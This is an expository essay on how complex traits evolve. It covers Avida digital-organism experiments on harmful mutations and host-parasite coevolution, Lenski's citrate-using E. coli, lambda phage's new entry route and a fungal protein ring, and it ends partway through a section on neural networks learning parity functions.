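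Neutral mutations matter too, and harmful ones can partly replace them. In one set of populations without neutral mutations, the successful lineages contained 424 harmful mutations that later became beneficial, compared with 106 in the controls. When Covert removed both kinds, fitness was well below the level reached when only neutral mutations were removed.

### Why short valleys can be crossed

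A fitness valley is a stretch of lower-fitness forms between a population and a better form. A population can cross one without all its members becoming less fit. A harmful mutation appears in one organism, which may leave a few descendants before its line dies out. If one of those descendants acquires a second mutation, and the two mutations together make it fitter than the original form, its own descendants can take over the population.

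Suppose that in a population of 10,000, any particular change to a particular instruction has a 0.0002 chance of occurring per birth, as in Covert's runs (0.005/25). A change that lowers fitness by 10% then arises in about two births per generation (10,000 × 0.0002). As in Barton and Zuidema's calculation, each new carrier starts a family of about 1/0.1 = 10 carriers in total, including itself, so the population contains about 20 carriers at any time. If a second, equally rare change turns the loss into a large gain, it occurs among these carriers at a rate of 20 × 0.0002 = 0.004 per generation, or once every 250 generations on average.

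Suppose that two harmful changes must occur before the useful one, and that organisms with both are also 10% less fit than the original. The 20 carriers of the first change produce an organism with both once in 250 generations on average. Its family again totals 10 organisms, so the population contains an average of 0.04 of them. The useful change then takes an average of 1/(0.04 × 0.0002) = 125,000 generations. Each further harmful step multiplies the wait by 0.1/0.0002 = 500.

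| Harmful steps before the gain | Average wait in generations | Chance of crossing in 45,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | Nearly certain |
| 2 | 125,000 | About 30% |
| 3 | 62.5 million | About 1 in 1,400 |
| 4 | 31 billion | About 1 in 700,000 |

These figures are for one valley whose mutations must occur in a fixed order. A real population could cross any of many valleys, so its chance of making some long crossing is higher. A valley's depth matters much less than its length. A fitness loss of 50% instead of 10% would raise the one-step wait only from 250 generations to 1,250.

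If the mutation rate were ten times lower, the one-step wait would be 100 times longer. This helps explain why Covert and colleagues found that a much lower mutation rate reduced or eliminated the benefit of harmful mutations. A much higher rate did the same, perhaps because further mutations break up good combinations before they spread. Sexual recombination did not remove the benefit.

The chance of crossing a valley also depends on timing. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Ferguson, Ofria and Bohm, 2024) used a simpler model than Avida, with 512 organisms in a line and five harmful steps between one peak and the next. Only 1.3% of populations crossed the valley within 5,000 generations. (This is still far more than expected from the table, mainly because each next mutation was about 30 times as likely here.) Of the populations that did cross, 14% crossed a second valley within another 5,000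 generations, usually soon after the first. Each crossing raised fitness tenfold, so while the new type was still spreading, its members could carry several harmful mutations and still reproduce faster than the old type beside them. Once the old type had gone, the chance of another crossing fell back to about its original level.

### Necessary mutations and hitchhikers

A harmful mutation in a successful lineage may have been only a hitchhiker that spread with a useful one. The reversal test that Lenski and colleagues applied to the mutation before EQU can check for this by restoring the original instruction in a later genome. If fitness rises, the mutation is still harmful and was a hitchhiker. If fitness falls, later changes have come to depend on the mutation.

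Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, used this test on simulated RNA molecules whose fitness depended on how closely they folded into a target shape. More than half of the initially harmful mutations that reached at least 95% of a population had become beneficial while spreading.

Covert applied the test to the lineages of the 50 control populations. These lineages contained 22,263 mutations, 626 of which initially lowered fitness by more than 1%. Of those 626, 158 were hitchhikers, and another 106 became beneficial and left the lineage fitter than it was before the harmful mutation. At the end, 53 of the initially harmful mutations were still present, including 36 of the 106 that became beneficial and one of the hitchhikers.

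In one of the 36, a harmful mutation opened a route to EQU. An earlier mutation had made the program copy itself faster but had also made EQU hard to reach. The harmful mutation undid the gain in speed and cut fitness by 9%. Only one organism had the resulting genotype. A neutral mutation followed, producing a genotype shared by 28 organisms, and then a third mutation produced EQU and multiplied fitness by eight. Without the harmful mutation, the third would have lowered fitness by 99%.

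The reversal test shows that the finished program depended on the harmful mutation, but evolution might have reached EQU without it. To test this, Covert restarted evolution from the organism with the mutation and, separately, from its parent, using 20 populations for each and allowing no new harmful mutations. EQU evolved in all 20 populations that started with the mutation and in none that started from the parent. When Covert restarted from the parent with all mutations allowed, 13 of 20 populations evolved EQU, nine using the original harmful mutation and four using other harmful mutations. The parent therefore needed a harmful mutation to evolve EQU in the time available, but it didn't have to be the original one.

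Covert ran the same paired comparison for all 36 harmful mutations. In 11 cases, the populations that started with the mutation ended up significantly fitter than those that started from the parent, and in no case were they significantly less fit. Six of the differences were at least tenfold and came from new functions, while the other five came from faster copying. In a blog post, Covert calls the 11 mutations "necessary for the populations' continued evolution". That is a little too strong, because the restarts lasted only 20,000 updates and a slower route without the mutation might exist.

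The other 25 showed no significant difference. In one of these cases, two mutations together produced EQU, and either could come first. One order began with a mutation that reduced fitness by about 4%, and the other began with a neutral one. When Covert restarted 50 populations from the parent with all mutations allowed, 19 took the harmful order and 21 took the neutral one. A harmful step in a lineage's history therefore doesn't show that the lineage lacked a better route.

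### Small and large populations

In the example above, the harmful form stays rare until the second mutation rescues it. In a very small population, it can instead spread to every organism by chance. Chance outweighs selection when a mutation reduces fitness by up to roughly 10% in a population of ten, but only up to roughly 0.01% in a population of 10,000.

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, tested the effect in Avida. They removed all the idle instructions from the ancestor, leaving only the 15 needed for copying, so a population had to evolve longer genomes before it could perform logic functions. They ran 100 populations of each size for 250,000 generations.

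| Organisms | Median final genome length | Median number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 1 |

Populations of 1,000 also evolved a median of one function, while those of 20 to 100 evolved a median of none. Genomes in the smallest populations grew largely through slightly harmful insertions that spread by chance, and later mutations could turn the extra instructions into functions. Large populations rarely kept harmful insertions, but they produced enough mutations to include rare insertions that were immediately useful.

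Small populations are not a generally better way to evolve complex features. Forty-seven of the 100 populations of ten died out as their growing genomes accumulated damage, and the medians exclude them. Longer genomes also mutated more often. When LaBar and Adami held the mutation rate per genome constant, none of the populations of ten died out, but their median fell from four functions to two. The smallest populations' advantage also depended on insertions being as common as deletions. With nine deletions for every insertion, which is closer to the bias in many bacteria, only the largest populations typically evolved any functions.

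### Replaying a lineage to find the decisive mutations

Covert used restarts to compare an organism with its parent. Repeating these restarts along a whole lineage shows how each mutation changed the chance of a later ability evolving. Biologists do the same with frozen bacteria, but in Avida they can restart from every ancestor.

*Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) used this method to study how programs evolved the ability to learn. The organisms followed a path marked by numbers, including one that meant "turn left" and one that meant "turn right". Those two numbers were chosen at random for each organism at birth, so it could not inherit their meaning and had to learn it. Every correct move raised fitness by 25%, which rewarded partial success. Even so, only 16 of 200 populations ended up with organisms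 that learned reliably. In most populations, the organisms made mistakes and corrected them instead.

Ferguson and Ofria chose four successful lineages and restarted evolution from every fiftieth step, usually with 50 populations each time. They then restarted from every step in the stretch where the chance of evolving learning rose most. In each lineage, one step raised the chance by between 36 and 64 percentage points, and learning appeared 8 to 91 steps later. Two of these four steps were neutral when they occurred, one was beneficial and one was harmful.

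The harmful mutation had the largest effect. Before it, the program tested which of two numbers was smaller, and this gave the right turn for only about half of the organisms. The mutation made the program test whether the numbers were equal instead. The change destroyed the partial learning the program had, but six steps later another mutation made the new test useful, and reliable learning followed.

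Progress towards learning could also be lost. In another lineage, the chance that learning would evolve rose above 50% and then fell to about 20%. The program stored the number for a left turn but did not yet use it, so storing it brought no reward and later mutations destroyed the storage. Fitness did not reflect either the rise or the fall.

These percentages are probably too high for the original populations. Escondo and Ferguson, in *Summarizing Populations*, compared ways of restarting evolution in a simpler model where they could copy an entire population exactly. Restarts from members of the lineage that eventually won gave consistently higher chances of success than restarts from the whole population. A promising mutant in the original population begins as one organism among many and may die out, but when evolution restarts from that mutant, every organism descends from it. For the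 same reason, Covert's 20 successes out of 20 show what the harmful mutation made possible but don't measure how likely its first carrier was to survive.

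## Parasites in place of graded rewards

In the 2003 experiment, harder functions earned larger rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, including Lenski and Ofria, instead made all nine functions equally useful and added parasites to half of the populations. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

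### The set-up

Hosts in this version of Avida need a resource to reproduce. There is only one kind of resource, which flows into their world at a constant rate, and a host can take it up by performing any of the nine functions. A host gets no more of it from performing EQU than from performing NOT, and the longer code for EQU may even slow the host down.

A parasite is also a program that copies itself, but it runs on processing time taken from a host. It can infect any host that performs at least one of the same functions, even if their code for that function is completely different. The functions that bring a host resources therefore also expose it to infection. Once it infects a host, the parasite takes 80% of the host's processing time.

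Every run began with one host that could perform only NOT, in a world with room for 14,400 hosts. After 2,000 updates, Zaman and colleagues added 400 parasites, which could also perform only NOT. The ancestral parasite reproduced nearly three times as fast as the ancestral host and had twice as many mutations per copy. The runs lasted 500,000 updates, or about 7,900 of the ancestral host's generations.

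The researchers measured complexity as the smallest number of NAND operations needed for a host's hardest function, averaged over the population. Complexity rose even without parasites, but slowly and not very far. They compare this to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's image of a drunkard who leaves a pub and staggers about at random, eventually reaching the kerb because the pub wall blocks him on the other side. The hosts started with one of the two simplest functions, and any mutant without a function starved, so random change could only make them more complex. In 50 runs, this drift never led to EQU.

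### Why the hosts kept changing

Suppose parasites infect a share q of the hosts that perform NOT. Those hosts keep an average of 1 − 0.8q of their processing time. A host that gets its resources by performing a function no parasite can perform therefore runs 1/(1 − 0.8q) times as fast as the average NOT host. If parasites infect five-eighths of the NOT hosts, it runs twice as fast, an advantage equal to the reward for NOT in the 2003 study. The advantage disappears when the parasites acquire the new function.

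This explains why hosts abandoned NOT, but not why some of them ended up with EQU. The first new function was nearly always NAND, which is just as simple as NOT, so the hosts could have alternated between the two indefinitely, with the parasites following them. A complex function doesn't protect a host from a parasite that can also perform it, so this wasn't an arms race like the one between cheetahs and gazelles, in which each side gains by being faster.

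Zaman and colleagues propose that the parasites had a kind of memory. Individual parasites often came to perform four or five functions, so they could still attack types of host that had become rare. Most hosts performed only one, because a second would have exposed them to more parasites and they did not need it for food. Parasites could still infect a host that returned to NOT, so it was safest for a host to switch to a function that hosts had not yet used. Simple functions arise most easily by mutation, so hosts tended to use those first, and the remaining ones were usually harder.

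The surviving hosts were diverse enough to sustain such versatile parasites. In populations that kept their parasites, the last common ancestor of all the hosts typically lived 3% of the way through the run, so separate lineages had coexisted for almost the whole run. In populations without parasites, that ancestor typically lived 70% of the way through.

If this explanation is right, parasites favour unused functions rather than complex ones as such. This is supported by further runs in which the first hosts and parasites performed only EQU. The hosts initially escaped by switching to simpler functions, and their complexity fell rapidly. Once they had used up the easy escapes, their complexity levelled off at about the same value as in the runs that began with NOT, well above the value without parasites.

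### Removing parts of the interaction

The researchers also altered what the parasites could do:

| Treatment | Parasites | Final complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | Evolve along with the hosts | Highest |
| Cured | Disappear halfway through the run | Intermediate |
| Frozen | Keep the same mix of genotypes throughout | Intermediate |
| Replayed | Repeat the changes of an earlier run | Intermediate |
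| Challenge | One mutant at a time | Same as without parasites |
| No parasites | None | Lowest |

In the cured populations, the researchers killed all the parasites after 250,000 updates. These hosts ended up much less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that never had any. Pressure from parasites was therefore needed to maintain much of the complexity as well as to produce it.

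The challenge treatment was meant to erase the parasites' memory. The researchers generated mutants of a host and picked one that resisted the current parasite. They then picked a mutant parasite that could infect this new host, and repeated the process for up to 50 rounds. With only one host type to attack at a time, a parasite gained little by keeping its old functions. The resulting hosts were no more complex than those that evolved without parasites. This fits the memory explanation, but the treatment also removed competition within each population and left far less time for evolution, so the loss of memory may not be the only cause of the result.

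For the frozen treatment, the researchers saved the parasites from the midpoint of each coevolution run and gave every newborn parasite a genotype drawn at random from that list. The hosts faced a varied set of parasites that could not adapt to them. In the replay treatment, the list changed every 1,000 updates to follow the earlier run, so the parasites changed but still did not respond to the current hosts. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than evolution without parasites, but much less complex hosts than coevolution did.

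The replay result is harder to interpret because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 populations, including 12 in which the original parasites had also died out. Many of these hosts therefore spent part of the run without pressure from parasites. But the frozen populations also fell short in complexity, and only three of those 49 lost their parasites. A varied set of parasites therefore helps, but it helps much more if the parasites adapt each time hosts evolve a way to escape them.

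### Genomes that switch functions easily

Coevolution also changed what mutations did to the hosts. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host genotype from each population and tested every possible single-instruction mutation. Mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

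Such a switch is useful because a host that gains the new function first is still open to attack, while one that loses the old function first cannot feed itself. Selection cannot reward a genome for mutations that have not happened yet, but lineages that switch easily are more likely to escape the next parasite, so the survivors tend to have such genomes. To check whether the difference was instead a by-product of the harder functions these hosts performed, the researchers compared pairs of hosts from the two treatments that performed exactly the same functions. The hosts from the parasite runs still switched more easily.

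### Useful intermediates and a reason to leave them

The 2003 comparison between graded rewards and a reward for EQU alone could not show whether simpler functions only had to be useful or whether each harder function also had to bring a larger reward. The later experiment separates these possibilities because its hosts could live on any simple function, and no function brought a larger reward than another. Without parasites, a host that performed NOT had nothing to gain from a harder function, and EQU never evolved. EQU did evolve when parasites were present, so useful simpler functions were enough with parasites but not by themselves.

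Hosts still needed a working function at each stage to survive, since one with only half the code for EQU and no working function would have starved. Parasites now gave hosts an advantage for moving on to new functions, and the functions they favored changed as the parasites evolved. The researchers still decided that all nine functions would provide food and that parasites would attack through shared functions, but they did not have to rank the functions by difficulty. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparable effect in a biological virus, whose path to a new ability depended on changes in its bacterial host.

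The result does not depend on Avida. In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues recreated the experiment in separate software called Symbulation, again with equal rewards. EQU evolved in 16 of 50 populations with parasites. Populations without parasites, or with helpful partners that donated processing time to the host, evolved at most functions as simple as NOT. Hosts with parasites had the fewest generations, about 8,600 on average compared with 11,600 for hosts living alone, so extra generations cannot explain their success.

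However, Kelley and colleagues had to set a minimum lifespan, because in trial runs without one, hosts evolved to skip most of their own code and rarely acquired a new function under any conditions. They also counted a function as evolved if at least 2.5% of hosts performed it at any point, so the 16 populations counted for EQU may include some that later lost it.

Each parasite in Symbulation could perform only one kind of function, so, unlike in Avida, no single parasite could carry a memory of several hosts. Any memory had to be stored in the mix of different parasites, which may be less reliable. *Saved by the Symbiont*, by Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues, used the same software and restriction, but its parasites made hosts more likely to die during periodic stress. Complex functions evolved again, but the hosts kept switching back to simple ones.

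*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that memory reduces such cycling. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in shared computer memory. In each round, they evolved a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Increasing the number of remembered winners from one to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors trios, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77%. Over successive rounds, the programs also beat or tied with more human-written opponents that they had not trained against. Programs evolved against one fixed opponent beat or tied with an average of only 27.9% of human-written programs. The study measured how widely the programs succeeded, not how complex they were, and the language model's changes were not random mutations.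 The result therefore supports the claim that memory reduces cycling, but not the claim that memory leads to complexity.

### Environments that change by themselves

Parasites can change which traits are rewarded, but an experimenter can also change the rewards on a schedule, regardless of how the organisms evolve. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019) describes an experiment of this kind in Avida, using populations that could already perform XOR and EQU. XOR always earned a reward. In a mild version, the 32-fold reward for EQU came and went in cycles of about 30 generations. In a harsh version, a 32-fold penalty replaced that reward for half of each cycle.

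The harsh populations came to lose EQU and regain it easily. Their genomes accumulated stretches of code that had helped perform EQU until a mutation elsewhere disabled them. After one mutation destroyed EQU, a different one could restore it more often than in populations with constant rewards. The leftover code may have helped, but its amount explained only a little of the variation between genomes.

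The harsh cycles also drove populations through many more genetic changes, so they discovered a median of 28 other functions that brought no reward, compared with 22 in the other populations. But when Canino-Koning and colleagues rewarded each of 75 additional functions with a 20% increase in speed, the harsh populations discovered fewer of them than the mild ones and performed far fewer at any one time. An organism that mistimed EQU lost so much that a 20% gain elsewhere hardly mattered. When the cycles stopped, discovery recovered to the level of the populations with constant rewards.

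The researchers conclude that such cycles "only re-tread existing phenotypic ground". Organisms benefit from returning to an old function when rewards alternate between two sets, but doing so is dangerous when parasites have a memory.

Nahum, West and colleagues, in *Improved Adaptation in Exogenously and Endogenously Changing Environments*, found that Avida populations often reached higher fitness in their original environment after a temporary change in conditions. The benefit was especially strong when the temporary conditions penalised whatever was common, as parasites tend to do. This may be because the change can remove a fitness peak on which a population is stuck, letting it cross what would otherwise be a valley.

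Being able to switch functions also differs from being able to find new ones. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues alternated between two Avida environments, each of which rewarded the functions that the other penalised. When the environment switched about every 30 generations, a median of about 46,000 of the 3.1 million genomes within two mutations of the most common one were perfectly suited to the other environment. In one of the constant environments, the median was one. When the mutation rate could also evolve, it ended up more than 100 times as high under this switching as in that constant environment.

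Kumawat and colleagues then moved the organisms to a new environment with 127 unfamiliar functions. Organisms from runs with a fixed mutation rate all adapted about equally well, whatever their history, so having many useful switches in the genome gave no detectable advantage. Organisms that had evolved a high mutation rate under regular switching acquired a median of about 42 functions, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Giving the other organisms the evolved mutation rates reproduced the differences. The hosts that evolved with parasites may therefore have been better at regaining functions their ancestors had used than at evolving new ones, since the 2014 count of switching mutations did not distinguish between the two.

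## Bacteria and viruses that gained new abilities in the laboratory

Biologists can restart evolution from frozen bacteria, much as researchers restart it from saved ancestors in Avida. They have used this method to study how a population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to use a new food and how a virus evolved a second way to enter its host. No one could observe a protein ring in fungi gaining a part long ago, so researchers rebuilt its ancestral proteins and tested them in living yeast.

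### A population that came to use citrate

In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings) before the glucose runs out. They freeze a sample every 500 generations. The medium contains about 12 molecules of citrate for each molecule of glucose, because laboratories kept using a 1950 recipe long after its original purpose had gone. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which is one of the traits that define the species.

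In January 2003 one of the twelve cultures turned unusually cloudy. Blount (2011) recounts in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that contamination had caused every earlier case of this, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population from its frozen sample at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it turned cloudy again, and tests showed that its *E. coli* were growing on citrate. The oldest sample found to contain citrate users was from generation 31,500, when they made up 0.5% of the population. According to Zimmer, they rose to 19% over the next 1,000 generations and then nearly vanished before taking over. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other eleven populations had gained the ability after more than 60,000 generations.

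Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, divide this history into preparation, first appearance and improvement. The first appearance is the easiest to explain. The bacteria already had a gene, citT, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but they used it only when oxygen was absent. A copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that included citT. This put one copy under the control of a different promoter (a piece of DNA that switches genes on), which works when oxygen is present.

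The new ability was extremely weak. When Blount and colleagues built the same arrangement into a related strain that could not use citrate, the bacteria did not start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, much longer than the 24 hours between transfers in the long-term experiment. Even so, the altered strain had a competitive advantage of about 1%.

Further mutations improved growth on citrate. Some later bacteria had up to nine copies of the new arrangement, and Blount and colleagues showed that extra copies were enough to produce strong growth on citrate. Another mutation switched on a gene called dctA, which lets the cell recover the succinate it releases in exchange for citrate. Strains with only the citT duplication and the dctA mutation can use all the citrate, according to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*.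 But the bacteria remained poorly suited to citrate. An abstract in the publication list of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) reports that many cells were still dying after citrate users had evolved for another 2,500 generations.

### Evidence from the replays

The long delay might mean that citrate use needed one extremely rare mutation that could occur at any time, or that earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in replays published in 2008. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor. At 95% confidence, this puts the ancestor's rate of mutation to citrate use below about 3/(8.4 × 10¹²), or 3.6 in 10 trillion, per cell. They also found none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 strains taken from the first 15,000 generations.

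In all, the researchers replayed evolution from 270 strains and obtained 17 new citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 of the strains, all from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations therefore made the ability more likely to evolve, although even bacteria with those mutations rarely gained it.

Genome sequences show that preparation for citrate use probably took at least two mutations. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three lineages, all of which survived until citrate use evolved. In the lineage that evolved it, 8 of 37 strains tested in the replays produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two lineages combined. The simplest explanation is that one preparatory mutation occurred before the lineages split and another occurred only in the successful lineage.

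Several different mutations could complete the ability, as with EQU in Avida, so the preparation did not just make one particular duplication more likely. Blount and colleagues examined 19 mutants that had regained citrate use in replays. Eight had duplications similar to the original, six had a piece of mobile DNA inserted near citT, and most of the others had different rearrangements.

### Whether the preparatory mutations were useful

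To find out when the first step would have helped, Leon and colleagues inserted a switched-on copy of citT into 25 strains from the population's history. They then let each altered strain compete with a matching strain that lacked the insertion. The table gives the results for the lineage that led to citrate use.

| Generations | Effect of the first step on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
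| Before 10,000 | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The early benefit is uncertain, since the ancestor gained only about 1%, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. The later harm is clear. The first step towards citrate use may therefore have been slightly useful at the start, before other mutations turned it into a fitness valley. (The original replays may have missed such weak early mutants, because they could find only bacteria that grew noticeably on citrate.)

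Early on, many other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than weak citrate use did. Bacteria with those mutations would have displaced the weak citrate users, despite their slight benefit, before dctA or extra copies of citT could help them. By generation 29,000, most of the large improvements had occurred, and a gain of 2.4% was better than that of a typical successful mutation. This kind of competition mattered less for EQU in Avida because the reward for EQU was so large.

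The mutations that probably made the first step toward citrate use harmful, and later harmless again, seem to have spread for reasons unrelated to citrate. All twelve populations acquired mutations in the gene nadR, and deleting this gene makes the ancestor fitter. In the lineage that evolved citrate use, the nadR mutation occurred at about the time the first step became harmful. Mutations in two other genes, arcB and gltA, appeared at about the time the harm disappeared. Both improve growth on acetate, a waste product that *E. coli* makes from glucose. When researchers removed the gltA mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the citT duplication became highly harmful.

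At least one preparatory mutation was therefore useful in itself, but others may not have been. Leon and colleagues could not identify the mutation that made the first step beneficial again around generation 29,000. Their main candidate lies near genes for making amino acids, but they had not tested its effect.

The citrate case differs from the 2003 Avida lineage, where EQU reused code from simpler rewarded functions. Adapting to grow better on acetate changed the cell's metabolism so that importing citrate was harmless, but it was not a simpler form of citrate use. A list of the parts needed for citrate use might leave it out.

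### How new the ability was

Critics of Lenski's experiment argue that it produced little that was new. Barry Hall isolated citrate-using *E. coli* in 1982 after only 14 days. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* describes a repeat of Hall's experiment, with citrate as the only food. Several mutants arose independently within 12 to 100 generations. They had the same type of mutation as Lenski's bacteria, with extra copies of citT and a promoter that works in oxygen.

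The critics are right that no new gene was necessary. The bacteria already had a citrate transporter, and the mutations changed when the cells made it. The case is therefore poor evidence about how new proteins arise, but better evidence for Darwin's argument that evolution can put existing parts to new uses.

Much the same change took up to eight weeks in experiments that starved the bacteria, but about 15 years in the long-term experiment. If citrate is the only food, bacteria that cannot use it do not multiply, so even a very weak ability to use it is a huge advantage. Slower growth on glucose does no harm, and mutations that improve glucose use offer no competing advantage. Lenski's bacteria, however, receive fresh glucose every day and stop growing for only 16 to 18 hours before the next transfer. Leon and colleagues therefore argue that direct selection for citrate use hides the need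 for preparation. The time needed for even a short series of mutations can depend heavily on how much advantage the first one gives.

### A virus that gained a second entry route

Lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli*. It uses its J protein to attach to LamB, a protein on the bacterium's surface. In 2012 Justin Meyer and colleagues, including Lenski, reported that lambda had evolved to infect bacteria through another surface protein, OmpF, in 24 of 96 populations. Gupta and colleagues note that two later experiments in their laboratory had the same success rate, 3 of 12 populations each.

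The new route required four mutations in the gene for J. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance per copy of the virus, all four would occur together about once in 10²⁸ copies. But Meyer and colleagues found that early mutations in J improved infection through LamB, the original route, so selection could accumulate them before lambda could use OmpF. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* examined six viruses that had acquired some of the necessary mutations. All six attached to the original bacteria much faster than their ancestor did.

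The bacteria evolved too, and this changed which viruses selection favoured. Mutations in a bacterial gene called malT greatly reduced the amount of LamB, which made the bacteria almost completely resistant. This resistance made better attachment even more valuable to the virus, and selection became stronger for four of the six intermediate viruses. A virus that could use OmpF could also infect many bacteria that its competitors could not.

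Meyer and colleagues found that mutations in two other bacterial genes, manY and manZ, prevented lambda from evolving to use a new attachment point. These mutations interfere with the passage of lambda's DNA into the cell after the virus has attached, so attaching at a different point is of little use. The manY and manZ mutations usually appear later than malT mutations, according to *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host*, partly because a repetitive stretch of malT mutates unusually often.

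The order of the host's changes may matter as well. Gupta and colleagues started twelve populations with bacteria that already had a malT mutation, and lambda did not evolve to use OmpF in any of them within 31 days. At the usual success rate of one in four, the probability of twelve failures would be 0.75¹², or about 3%. Twelve populations are too few to show that lambda cannot evolve to use OmpF under these conditions, but the result suggests that it benefits from adapting to ordinary bacteria before it meets resistant ones.

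The lambda experiments support the conclusion from the Avida populations with parasites, but with the roles reversed, because the hosts' resistance favored changes in the virus. The experimenters still chose two organisms that could evolve in response to each other, and the outcome depended on which kind of resistance the bacteria acquired.

### A ring that gained a necessary part

A part can also become necessary without ever having provided a known benefit. This happened in a rotating ring of proteins, part of a pump that makes some compartments of the cell acidic by moving protons across membranes. In animals, the ring has two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi, it has a third, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing.

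In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues investigated how the third protein became necessary. They compared 139 modern proteins from this family and inferred the most probable sequences of their ancestors. They found that Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single protein, whose gene duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, roughly 800 million years ago.

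The researchers made the ancestral genes and put them into yeast that lacked some or all of its own ring proteins. Such yeast cannot grow in a medium with a lot of calcium chloride, so growth shows that the pump works. The single ancestor of Vma3 and Vma11 could replace either of them. Together with the ancestral form of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins, so a ring with two kinds of protein could do the job that now requires three.

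The third protein became necessary because the two copies lost different abilities. The ancestral protein could fit on either side of Vma16. After the duplication, the copy that became Vma3 could no longer fit on one side, and the copy that became Vma11 could no longer fill all the other positions, so the ring could close only with both proteins. When Finnigan and colleagues introduced individual historical mutations into the ancestral protein, one destroyed its ability to replace Vma3 and another greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11.

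The ring's third protein did not have to be useful when it appeared, unlike the additions in Muller's argument. A duplicate gene can spread by chance, and one copy can lose an ability without harm while the other still has it. Once each copy has lost a different ability, selection preserves both.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI, 2012) presented the result as an answer to the problem of irreducible complexity. It answers one form of the argument, which infers from knockout tests that a structure could never have worked with fewer parts. The ring now needs all three of its proteins, but a simpler version worked with fewer. However, the pump already worked before the duplication, and the experiment does not explain how the pump first arose.

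Finnigan and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation may have brought some benefit. They found no sign of a new function, but they tested growth only under conditions in which the ring was known to matter. Such a test could easily miss a 1% advantage, which would be enough for selection to favour the change in a large population. The third part can be explained without a benefit, but the evidence does not rule one out.

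*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble the one in fungi. In the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Molecular time travel* (2020), Joseph Thornton, who also worked on the ring, describes another way complexity can evolve without benefit, which he contrasts with the evolution of the eye. After two proteins have joined, the surfaces between them can accumulate water-repellent patches. These do no harm while they are hidden, but would if the proteins separated. The proteins can therefore become permanently joined even if joining never improved what either one did.

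Both processes can contribute to the same molecule. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, consists of four joined proteins. According to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, there may have been no benefit when two proteins first joined. When pairs later combined into groups of four, each protein could immediately affect how tightly the others held oxygen, which was useful.

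## Neural networks learning a function with and without its simpler parts

Lenski's team ran 50 populations to find out what happens when only EQU earns a reward. A similar comparison for neural networks, which learn by gradient descent instead of mutation and selection, is simple enough to work out by hand. Each input is +1 or −1. The product of two inputs is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so x₁x₂ is EQU in another notation. A longer product is +1 if an even number of its inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Computer scientists call these products parity functions.

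Suppose a network receives d random, independent inputs and must predict a label that depends on only three of them, with no indication of which three. The label is either the product x₁x₂x₃ alone or the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which adds two simpler terms.

### What a partial answer is worth

The correlation between a guess and the label is the average of guess × label over all possible inputs. Two facts are enough to calculate it: an input multiplied by itself is always 1, and a product of different inputs averages 0 because it is +1 as often as −1.

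| Guess | Guess × bare product | Average | Guess × staircase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂x₃ | 0 | 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ | 1 |
| x₂ | x₁x₃ | 0 | x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₁x₃ | 0 |
| x₃ | x₁x₂ | 0 | x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | x₃ | 0 | x₂ + 1 + x₃ | 1 |
| x₁x₃ | x₂ | 0 | x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₂ | 0 |
| x₂x₃ | x₁ | 0 | x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + x₁ | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 | x₂x₃ + x₃ + 1 | 1 |

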